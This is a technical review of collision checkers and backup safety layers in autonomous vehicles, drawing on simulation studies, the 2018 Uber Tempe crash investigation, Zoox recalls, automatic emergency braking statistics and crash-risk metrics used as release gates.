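Janssen and colleagues also tested a 2026 successor to TransFuser++ without a checker. It hit the other vehicle 8 times and nothing else, which was fewer total collisions than the older model had with its safety system. Running red lights is a fairly well-known hazard, and the training data for such models often includes it. A checker might be more useful in situations that a newer model has not yet learned, but the experiment didn't include any.

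In 2021, SafetyNet put a rule-based fallback behind a learned planner. According to Janssen and colleagues, the fallback could change a trajectory that was physically impossible, broke a traffic rule or would probably end in a collision.

Newer driving models that output their decisions in words offer another way to intervene. In *Commit2Drive* (2026), a fixed rule can replace the model's decision, and the model then generates a trajectory to carry it out. In one test run, 28% of the 26,209 decisions came from two such rules, and the trajectory matched all but three of these rule-based decisions. The overall driving score fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6. *Commit2Drive* tested whether the model would follow the rules and did not try to choose good ones, so the lower score is weak evidence about checkers in general. The same model produces both the rejected trajectory and its replacement,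 so a collision checker would have to test the replacement too.

### Borrowed perception

*Commit2Drive* also describes a collision involving another driving model, MindDrive. The model detected a pedestrian and output a decision to maintain speed, but planned a trajectory that accelerated. The car hit the pedestrian 0.8 seconds later. A checker could have caught this error without its own sensors, because the pedestrian was already on the model's list of objects.

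*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that relies even more on the driving model. It compares the trajectory with the model's own written description of the intended manoeuvre. This should catch a model that describes slowing down and then accelerates, as MindDrive did in another collision. But a model that has missed a pedestrian will probably describe an empty road and plan to drive along it, so the description and trajectory will match and the monitor will not detect the error. CATPlan, a 2025 module that predicts collisions from an end-to-end model's internal state, probably has a similar weakness.

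Janssen and colleagues' checker took its object positions from the driving model too. The simulator supplied exact speeds, lane assignments and map data. Their results therefore concern bad decisions about objects already detected, and don't show how the system would cope with an object that was missed.

### A simple lidar check for missed obstacles

Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, tackled missed obstacles directly. They put a second detector behind Baidu's Apollo 5.0 driving software, a conventional system several generations older than the models above. The detector uses no neural network. It groups lidar points by the angles between them, which makes it possible to calculate when it will find an obstacle. With the simulated lidar, it always detects an obstacle of height y metres at a distance of x metres if

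y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

An obstacle 0.75 metres high, about the height of the back of a saloon car in their example, meets this condition at up to 21.2 metres. The car must be able to stop within that distance, less a safety margin, so its highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the braking rate, L the delay before braking and D the available distance. With a = 7.5 metres per second squared, L = 0.01 seconds and D = 21.1 metres, the limit is 17.7 metres per second, or about 40 miles per hour.

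The limit depends heavily on these assumptions. A delay of 0.3 seconds would lower it to 15.7 metres per second. An object 0.3 metres high, such as a person lying in the road, would lower it to 11.5 even with the original delay. Bansal and colleagues also give a rule of thumb for weather, under which the simulated lidar's range would fall from 100 metres to 10 in haze and 1 in dense fog. To meet its guarantee, the checker would then have to keep the car to about 12 metres per second in haze and 3.6 in dense fog.

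In the simulation, the researchers signalled to the checker that Apollo had missed a stationary obstacle, and the checker braked when its own detector found the obstacle. They report predictable, safe behaviour below the speed limit. Because they injected the fault, the trial tests the response to a missed obstacle but doesn't measure how often Apollo misses one. The guarantee also doesn't cover obstacles that move into the car's path, including a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

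*Perception Simplex*, a later version of the work, tested the detector on real lidar recordings from 16 of Waymo's clear-weather scenes. The detector passed the automatic test on 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that it had missed none. In 153 cases, the human-drawn box was larger than the object, and in the other 10, the detector had split one object into several. This is encouraging evidence for a simple checker, although the count almost certainly includes the same objects in many successive frames.

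A second perception system can also detect when the first has put an object in the wrong place. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues at Intel used lidar to check objects' positions and a simple motion model to check whether the objects moved plausibly. They started with perfect object lists from the CARLA simulator and altered some of the positions and speeds.

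The monitor caught more than 90% of position errors above 0.7 metres, or above 0.4 metres with a finer grid. It was worse at catching speed errors. It could flag a sudden error of 2 metres per second because such a jump implies an impossible acceleration. But it reliably caught constant errors only above 6 metres per second, and the researchers consider errors of about 3 metres per second potentially dangerous. The monitor would therefore probably miss a constant speed error like the one in the earlier RSS example.

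### Fast enough?

Checking a trajectory takes little time once the objects are known. In *Real-time safety assessment of trajectories for autonomous driving*, Dinh, Romano and colleagues (2021) ran a checker from the company IVEX on an automotive chip. Its rules came partly from RSS, and the simulator supplied perfect perception. It checked a five-second trajectory against 30 obstacles in under 40 milliseconds, and the time grew in proportion to the number of obstacles.

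In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Munich ran checks in an average of 1.1 milliseconds on an embedded processor, and the slowest took 1.2. A desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds, but its slowest check took 1.5, so the embedded processor was the better choice for meeting a deadline, despite being slower on average. The two teams' figures aren't comparable, because the Munich prototype checks whether the car can follow the trajectory and whether trajectories arrive on time, but doesn't yet check for obstacles. It also has no fallback and has only processed recorded trajectories.

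Simple lidar processing adds much less delay than learned perception. On a low-power processor, Buerkle and colleagues' position check took about 18 milliseconds and their motion check about 13. In *AutoAgent0*, the checker's object detector typically took 0.3 seconds on shared graphics processors, and checking a batch of trajectories took another 0.08 seconds. A car moving at 13 metres per second travels almost 4 metres while the detector runs.

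The recovery manoeuvres are slower still, because a vision-language model chooses among them. The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which typically took 4.7 seconds to answer. A car at 13 metres per second would cover 61 metres in that time, but the simulator paused until the answer arrived. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show protection during such a delay on a real road. A quick check could stop the car first and leave the slower model to work out how to get moving again. That arrangement would suit a robotaxi stuck behind roadworks better than a pedestrian emergency.

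### The uncounted false interventions

A checker has few chances to intervene falsely in a trial made up entirely of emergencies. The red-light runs were such a trial, because the researchers designed them so that a car that did nothing would probably crash. *AutoAgent0* did include ordinary routes, but it counted all interventions together. The full system switched to a recovery manoeuvre about 20 times per kilometre. A blocked car can trigger this repeatedly, and half the routes were deliberately difficult, so the figure can't be used to estimate false stops on ordinary roads. With perfect detection the rate was 26 per kilometre, which suggests that phantom objects weren't the main cause of the interventions.

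Stahl, Eicher and colleagues (2020), in *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested for false interventions on a small scale. Their Supervisor, the forerunner of Moller and colleagues' system, checked trajectories for an autonomous race car. It judged 32 artificial dangerous scenarios correctly and never intervened when the researchers replayed data from real runs. However, the car kept cautious distances from others in those runs, and the paper doesn't give their length. A developer would need about 3,000 hours of representative driving without a false stop to show with 95% confidence that false stops happen less than once in 1,000 hours.

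The standard for a correct intervention was also generous. The Supervisor could intervene as soon as the gap to the car ahead fell within the following car's braking distance, as if the car ahead might stop instantly. It had to intervene while full braking could still prevent a collision, assuming the car ahead kept its speed. If a car travelling at 13 metres per second follows one at 10, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared, any intervention at a gap between 12 metres and 0.6 metres would count as correct. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals were wide.

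Choosing a stricter standard isn't easy. In one of the IVEX simulations, another car cut in closely. The checker calculated that its own car needed to brake at 3.6 metres per second squared, and soon afterwards at 5.1. The prototype could only report this, and the car didn't brake. The other car then sped up, so they didn't collide. Braking would have been a false intervention if judged by the outcome, but justified given the information the checker had at the time. Dinh and colleagues note that the cars could have collided if the other one had not accelerated.

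False interventions can be a safety problem in traffic, as when a motorcycle ran into a braking Zoox test vehicle in 2024. Some researchers have nonetheless given them little weight on principle. Bansal and colleagues regard false lidar returns as a performance problem rather than a safety problem, and Buerkle and colleagues say much the same about phantom objects. Buerkle and colleagues did measure false alarms, and their motion check kept the rate below 0.5%. If that rate applied to each object at each update, checking 30 objects ten times a second could still produce more than one false alarm a second.

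### From the simulator to the road

The trials differ most in what the checker knew about the scene and where the errors came from.

| Trial | Checker's perception | Errors or hazards | False interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoAgent0* | Own detector and extra sensors | Planner's own mistakes | Not separated from necessary ones |
| Janssen and colleagues | Planner's detections and exact simulator data | Planner's own mistakes in staged conflicts | Not counted |
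| Bansal and colleagues | Own lidar detector | Injected missed obstacles | Not counted |
| Buerkle and colleagues | Own lidar check | Injected position and speed errors | Counted as false alarms, without braking |
| Dinh and colleagues | Exact simulator data | Staged hazards | Not counted |
| Stahl and colleagues | Assumed correct | Staged hazards and faults | None in replayed race data |

The study by Terrosi and colleagues described earlier comes closest to being complete because it counted both prevented crashes and false alarms. However, its planner crashed far more often than any robotaxi on public roads.

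The value of a checker depends on how often the planner makes such mistakes in real traffic, which none of these trials can show. The average result also depends on the mix of mistakes. In *AutoAgent0*, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points in scenarios that required changed behaviour, such as passing a blocked lane. It rose by 18 points where the car had to move sideways to avoid something, and not at all in a group of scenarios that tested robustness. The same checker could therefore be much more or less useful in a city with a different mix of mistakes, even if the simulator were perfectly realistic.

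Bansal and colleagues chose missed obstacles because they reviewed the fatal crashes involving driving automation and found that investigators had identified or suspected this fault in every one. That makes the fault realistic, but a list of crashes leaves out the miles driven without a crash and the missed obstacles that caused no harm.

A company could get a usable estimate of false interventions by running the checker silently on its road vehicles for enough ordinary miles and recording each time it would have intervened. Estimating how many collisions the checker prevents would take far longer, because the planner's dangerous mistakes are rare.

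## Crash investigations, recalls and crash statistics

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's logs, so its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), documents the planner's failure to respond to her in unusual detail. The car, a Volvo XC90, had its own automatic emergency braking, which could have acted as a second layer of protection, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated driving system was on.

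### The Tempe crash

The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when its radar detected the woman about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before impact. The sensors tracked her from then on, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
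| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
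| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Warning sounds, gentle slowing planned |

Each new classification erased her tracking history. Without that history the software could not calculate her speed, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted behaviour typical of that label, such as a vehicle or bicycle continuing along its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have expected her to cross away from a crosswalk, because Uber had not programmed it to, although Uber's operators said they routinely met pedestrians who did this.

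The positions in the NTSB's account imply that the pedestrian in the Uber crash was walking at roughly 1.6 metres per second. A tracker that ignored object labels and kept her earlier positions, like the one in Zoox's patents, could have measured that speed within about half a second. If she walked steadily, a straight-line prediction would then have shown her entering the car's path about five seconds before impact. Uber later simulated the crash with software that kept the tracking history and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In the simulation, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

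### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When it detected one, it suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it used this delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres.

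In Tempe the car covered about 19 metres during that second. Afterwards, the software would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision, not to make an impact less severe. Braking could no longer prevent this collision, so the software sounded a warning and planned only a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough to prevent the collision. At the rate the system was allowed to increase braking, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the logged speeds gives an impact at 30 miles per hour or more. With the faster increase that Uber adopted later, 20 metres per second cubed, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 miles per hour. The car could have stopped sooner than in either case.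 Police measured its average braking capability at the site as 0.92 g (about 9 metres per second squared), enough to stop it in about 21 metres, roughly the distance it had left.

Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

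### What Volvo's braking might have done

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for not running both systems together. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the Volvo's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. The selectors and guardians in the designs described earlier address such conflicts, but here the companies avoided them by removing the second system.

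Volvo later simulated the crash with its automatic braking switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

The simulated system braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software had recognised the emergency. Most of the difference in outcome therefore probably came from braking promptly and hard. A second system can prevent a crash without much better perception than the first if it acts on a detection that the first ignores.

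All 20 runs are versions of one event, so the 17 successes do not amount to an 85% effectiveness rate. Volvo, which had a commercial interest in the result, assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who kept walking in a straight line at constant speed. In the video, the real pedestrian looks towards the car about a second before impact, and someone who sees a car coming may stop.

The published limits of Volvo's system also do not match the simulation well. Its pedestrian function worked at up to 43 miles per hour and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 miles per hour. The car was travelling at almost 44, so a full reduction would have left it at about 16, not below 10 as in the simulation. The NTSB does not explain the difference. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided some physical evidence by driving the same model at a dummy with a bicycle on a closed course at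 the crash speed. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with the Volvo system switched on. It moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two companies agreed when each system's braking command would take priority. Uber also ended the suppression period, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and put a second operator back in each car. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour.

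Reconstructing one crash can show how a second layer might have helped, but not how often it would have braked unnecessarily. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Estimating the drawbacks of keeping Volvo's system on would require knowing how it would have behaved on all those trips, which the NTSB's crash investigation did not cover.

### Zoox's five recalls

Zoox filed five software recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, between March 2025 and July 2026. The Next Web called the July 2026 recall the fourth in roughly 13 months, but that count omits the March 2025 recall, and the four later filings span a little over 14 months. Zoox filed two versions of the July 2026 recall, so counting documents would give six.

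| Filed | Vehicles | Problem | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 258 | Unnecessary hard braking | False intervention |
| 1 May 2025 | 270 | Wrong prediction about a car leaving a driveway, followed by a collision | Missed intervention |
| 22 May 2025 | 270 | Lost track of a person lying beside the vehicle | Missed hazard, without a resulting collision |
| December 2025 | 332 | Unnecessary crossing of lane lines | Fault a collision checker would not normally address |
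| July 2026 | 105 | Failure to respond to heavy smoke | Missed hazard, possibly a common-cause failure |

The categories are inferences from what the vehicles did. Zoox does not mention the collision checker in any of the five filings, so it is unknown whether the checker intervened, failed to intervene or was even active. The number of vehicles recalled does not indicate severity, because each recall covers every vehicle that ran the affected software. All five recalls cover robotaxis, and the first four also cover converted test cars.

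### Unnecessary braking

On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a Zoox test car braked hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was speeding up behind it, apparently to overtake, ran into the car. Four days later in San Francisco, in the crash mentioned earlier, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and crossed from its left side to its right. By Zoox's account, the car wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit it.

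NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), the notice that opened the investigation, reports that both Zoox vehicles were converted Toyota Highlanders with a safety driver and that both motorcyclists had minor injuries. According to Claims Journal (2025), the problem with cyclists could arise when a light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk.

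NHTSA noted in *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) that in both crashes the car was braking for someone who was not ahead of it. Braking for a motorcycle that is closing in from behind makes a collision more likely. A checker that tested only whether two paths overlap could easily make this mistake, so it also has to establish whether braking would help. With a motorcycle behind, the search for sufficient braking in Zoox's patents could keep adding more braking without preventing the collision.

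NHTSA opened its investigation after two crashes, but *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which closed it, concludes that Zoox's vehicles contributed to four. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox had argued that the two problems were too rare and too minor to count as a defect, and said neither had recurred after 28 April 2024, but it still filed a recall. The recall covered 258 systems, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025).

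These crashes are the clearest evidence that false braking by Zoox's vehicles has hurt people. Strictly, they are false interventions only if the checker ordered the braking, and the primary planner may have ordered it instead. NHTSA asked Zoox for its monthly mileage and the number of times its software had braked harder than 0.4 g (about 3.9 metres per second squared), which would give a rate of hard braking per mile. But NHTSA treated all the driving hardware and software as one system in its letter, so even complete answers might not separate the checker's braking from the planner's.

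Hard braking can also hurt the people inside. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that a TechCrunch review of workplace records found at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. Zoox drivers said their converted cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. Some of this braking was for debris that did not exist, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*.

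Some of the abrupt stops followed a complete shutdown of the driving system after an internal fault. Zoox's patents generally describe a gentle stop after such faults, so the cars may not work as the patents describe, or the faults may also have prevented a gentle stop. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few for the millions of miles driven. Necessary braking can cause injuries, as when a Waymo test driver needed 175 days off work after a car braked hard for children in its path.

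### A wrong prediction and a person on the ground

The recall of 1 May 2025 looks most like a missed intervention. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car edging out of a driveway towards a Zoox vehicle's lane and then stopping. Above 40 miles per hour, the Zoox software could predict with too much confidence that the car would continue, and plan a path on that basis. An empty robotaxi collided with a passenger car this way in Las Vegas on 8 April, and nobody was hurt.

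Perception had detected the other car, but the system wrongly predicted what it would do. A checker that tracked the other car independently could have caught the error once that car stopped, though Zoox does not report whether it stopped early enough for this to help. A vehicle that brakes at 6.1 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds needs about 37 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour and 23 metres from 35. That difference may be why Zoox's simulations showed the problem only above 40 miles per hour. If the Zoox vehicle was already within its stopping distance when the other car stopped, a checker that could only brake would have reduced the impact speed but not prevented the crash.

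On 8 May 2025, someone on an electric scooter hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) gives the cause as a failure to keep detecting a person lying in certain places right next to the robotaxi when it is stopped or moving very slowly. Moving while someone is lying nearby is dangerous. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle threw her into its path.

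A checker could help here only if its sensors covered the ground beside the car and it could detect a person lying there. If it shared sensors with the main driving system, a blind spot close to the car could affect both. The "separate, parallel system" Zoox mentions in this filing detects impacts and alerts remote staff, so it is not the collision checker.

### Crossing lines and entering smoke

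In August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn and stopped partly in front of oncoming traffic. By early December, Zoox had found 62 cases in which its vehicles had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near a junction. None had led to a collision. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several causes, including wrongly labelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking a junction.

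A checker that tests only for collisions would not reject a path into the oncoming lane while that lane is empty. If a car then appears, braking could leave the robotaxi stopped in the wrong lane. A layer that also checks traffic rules, as Waymo says its own does, could reject the path before the vehicle crosses the line. Even then, the layer might allow the crossing as justified if another vehicle has been mislabelled.

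On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi approached a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and had no traffic cones closing it off. The vehicle drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Remote staff guided it as it backed out. Nobody was injured. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) is dated 8 July, and Zoox revised it eight days later, after releasing a software fix. Both versions leave the description of the cause blank.

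The hard braking could have come from the checker or the planner. The attempt to steer away is weak evidence for the planner, because the checker in Zoox's patents usually keeps the planned steering and adds braking. Neither system stopped the vehicle before it entered the scene. Smoke can degrade cameras and lidar together, so this may have been a common-cause failure. Alternatively, the software may have received adequate warning from its sensors but had no rule for responding to smoke. A sensor that works through smoke would help if the sensors were degraded, but would do little if the software lacked a rule.

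Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, which suggests that its vehicles rarely encounter heavy smoke. But Campbell (2026) reports in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* that NHTSA had recently called on companies to improve how their vehicles respond to emergencies.

Zoox's overall collision record is little evidence of how well its checker works. According to The Next Web, NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, and the company had driven about three million miles by August. That is roughly one collision every 24,000 miles, but the two figures cover different periods and perhaps different vehicles. The total also includes collisions of any cause. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents in Uber's earlier record, another vehicle had struck the test car.

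### Emergency braking in ordinary cars

Millions of ordinary cars have a simpler second layer, automatic emergency braking, which uses its own camera or radar to brake if the driver does not. Carmakers used to sell many models both with and without it, so researchers can compare crash rates on real roads. No such comparison exists for robotaxi checkers.

In *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes in 22 states. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often than the same models without them. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 56%.

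A warning without automatic braking reduced these crashes by 27%. If that figure also applied to the cars with both functions, the braking prevented a little under a third of the crashes that remained after the warning. A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it may not get the warning's share of the benefit. The checker in Zoox's patents can warn the planner, but a planner that has missed an object may not respond as a startled driver would.

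Later systems perform somewhat better. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, reported in 2025 that automatic braking reduced these rear-end crashes by 46% in model year 2015 to 2017 cars and by 52% in model year 2021 to 2023 cars.

The effect on crashes with pedestrians is smaller. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), Cicchino found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. There was no detectable benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more, or when the car was turning. The partnership found a reduction of only 9% in a broader group of crashes that also included cyclists. These real-world reductions are much smaller than in Volvo's simulation, where a car with ideal sensors avoided the pedestrian in 17 of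 20 runs.

Automatic braking also has side effects. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 after Honda owners reported that their cars had braked with nothing in the way. A car that brakes unexpectedly may be hit from behind, and a study can miss that crash if it counts only crashes in which the equipped car hits something.

The partnership's method of comparison can make an increase in crashes from behind look like a benefit, because it uses those crashes to estimate how much cars were exposed to traffic. If automatic braking reduced frontal crashes by 45% but made the car a hypothetical 10% more likely to be hit from behind, the ratio of frontal crashes to crashes from behind would fall to 0.55/1.10, or 0.50, of its earlier value. The system would then appear to prevent 50% of frontal crashes instead of 45%. A checker's evaluators should therefore count crashes from behind separately.

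The 50% figure can't be applied to robotaxis because many human drivers crash while looking elsewhere, and radar can easily detect a car that the driver didn't look at. Distraction doesn't affect a robotaxi's planner, and its errors are more likely to come in difficult conditions that also affect a checker. However, a checker can have better sensors than an ordinary car and can intervene earlier. The studies show that an independent braking layer can prevent many real crashes, even though it sometimes brakes unnecessarily. How many it would prevent in a car with a modern planner is still unknown.

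### Why Waymo's crash rate cannot settle the matter

Waymo has driven far more miles than Zoox, and its record is good. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. This figure includes only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's own comparison, which runs to the end of 2025, shows 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. The figures differ at least partly because they cover different kinds of crash.

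All these figures compare the whole service with human drivers. Waymo's vehicles have many sensors, have no drunk or drowsy drivers, and follow routes that the company chooses. The validation layer is one part of the service, and Waymo has not published crash rates for otherwise identical vehicles without it.

A fleet can have the same crash rate whether its collision checker is very useful or nearly useless. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and the robotaxis have 32. Other road users cause 28 of the 32, and no checker could prevent those. The other four come from planner errors that the checker missed. If the checker catches 90% of such errors, the planner would have caused 40 crashes without it, for a total of 68. If it catches 20%, the planner would have caused five, for a total of 33. The fleet has 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in both cases, but the checker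 prevents 36 crashes in the first case and only one in the second.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and judged that the company could probably not have prevented most of them. This suggests that few planner errors now end in a serious crash. The review can't be used to estimate how many planner errors the validation layer corrected, because the data doesn't include crashes that the layer prevented.

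Sorting crashes by fault can also hide the harm from false interventions. When a robotaxi brakes unnecessarily and the vehicle behind hits it, a reviewer may blame the driver behind for following too closely. In 25 of Uber's 37 crashes and incidents before the Tempe crash, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, but the NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking. Crash reports would need to record whether the vehicle was braking, which system triggered the braking, and what that system had detected to identify these cases.

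## Risk statistics: why expected crash rates miss rare emergencies

A crash rate describes software that has already driven, so Zoox has to predict the rate for a new version before releasing it, and the release depends on that prediction. Zoox calls its miles-per-event estimate CIF, for collisions, injuries and fatalities. CIF is a severity-likelihood metric, a risk measure that estimates how often to expect harm of each severity.

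### Zoox's release gate

Zoox's framework, as reprinted by CleanTechnica, covers harm to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It includes injuries from the lowest level of a standard medical scale, so a bruise can count. Zoox adds up the risk from its driving software, vehicle faults and fleet operations, including mistakes by remote staff. It repeats the calculation before every safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operating procedures, and makes the change only if the total meets its target.

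The addition uses events per mile, not miles per event. If the software causes one injury per 2 million miles, and vehicle faults and operations each cause one per 20 million, the total is 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.6 injuries per million miles, or about one injury every 1.7 million miles.

To estimate the software's share, Zoox simulates many situations and weights the results by how often its real fleet meets them. Zoox doesn't publish a formula, but its description amounts to

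R = Σ eᵢ × pᵢ

Here eᵢ is the exposure to situation i, or how often the vehicle meets it per mile, and pᵢ is the probability that the situation ends in harm of a given severity. Each severity level has its own sum, and the CIF figure is 1/R.

Zoox compares the result with human driving, using crash records and mileage estimates from US government sources. It adjusts for road speed, because a service that stays on city streets faces different risks from one that uses faster roads. Suppose human driving leads to 120 injuries per 100 million miles on slow streets and 60 on faster roads. The benchmark for a service that drives 80% of its miles on slow streets would be 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 60 = 108 injuries per 100 million miles.

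Zoox's target is to be "significantly safer" than this benchmark. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings, three weeks after recalling every robotaxi* (2026) points out that the company doesn't define "significantly" or publish the figure its fleet currently achieves. Outsiders can therefore examine the method but can't check whether the fleet meets the target, or by how much.

### An emergency that barely changes the total

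Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 100 injuries per 100 million miles from ordinary causes. One emergency, such as a child falling off a scooter into the car's path, arises once in that distance, and the car injures the child 10% of the time. The expected total is therefore 100.1 injuries. If a new software release injures the child every time, the expected total rises to 101.

The total has risen by 0.9%, and the miles per injury have fallen from about 999,000 to 990,000. If the release also prevents 1% of the ordinary injuries, the total becomes 99 + 1 = 100, which is lower than before. A gate based only on the total would then rate the new release as safer, although it can no longer handle the emergency at all.

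The same arithmetic can make a collision checker look harmful. Suppose the checker is the reason the car fails only 10% of the time in the emergency, but its false stops cause one injury per 100 million miles. Total injuries over that distance are 101.1 with the checker and 101 without it. The developer will see the false stops in ordinary driving logs and may never see the emergency, so it has a steady incentive to make the checker less sensitive.

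This low weight is a problem even if Zoox knows every number in the sum exactly, because an emergency that arises once in 100 million miles does account for few of the injuries. One remedy is to divide the total into categories. If the emergency belongs to a category with only 2 other injuries per 100 million miles, the new release raises that category's rate from 2.1 to 3, or by 43%. Waymo does something like this. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes acceptance criteria that take into account how severe a conflict could be and what role the vehicle plays in it.

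Nobody knows how often vehicles encounter these emergencies, and dividing the total into smaller categories doesn't help because it leaves less data for each. Zoox's 3 million miles would contain 0.03 of these emergencies on average, so there is a 97% chance that those miles contain none.

### Would a lethal emergency show up in the death rate?

Someone could object that the example should use deaths instead of injuries. Deaths are much rarer, so an emergency that kills people should be noticeable in the fatality figure even if it isn't in the injury figure.

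*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, gives the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose that each failure in the emergency is fatal, and that the robotaxis cause another 0.5 deaths over that distance in other ways. The new release then raises their rate from 0.6, well below the human rate, to 1.5, well above it, so in principle the gate should stop it.

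But that calculation assumes the emergency arises once in 100 million miles. A company that has never seen it can only put an upper limit on its frequency. If an event happens at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of not seeing it in n miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So after n miles without the event, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

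After 3 million miles without such an emergency, the upper limit on its rate is one per million miles, 100 times the rate in the example. A release that always fails in the emergency could therefore add anything from almost no deaths to 100 per 100 million miles. If Zoox entered a rate of zero because its logs contain no such emergency, how well the vehicle handles one would have no effect on the total. If Zoox entered the upper limit, a robotaxi would pass only if it almost never failed.

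Records of human crashes can help estimate how often a rare emergency arises, because Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. An emergency that arises once in 100 million miles happens about 30,000 times a year. However, the records leave out emergencies in which drivers avoided a collision, so a company can't work out how often the emergency arises without also knowing how often drivers crash in it. For example, 3,000 collisions a year could come from 30,000 emergencies if drivers crash in 10% of them, or from 300,000 if they crash in 1%.

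Comparing the self-driving system with a human driver in the same emergency avoids this difficulty, because both have the same exposure and it cancels out. Zoox supplements CIF with a simulated test set based on this kind of comparison.

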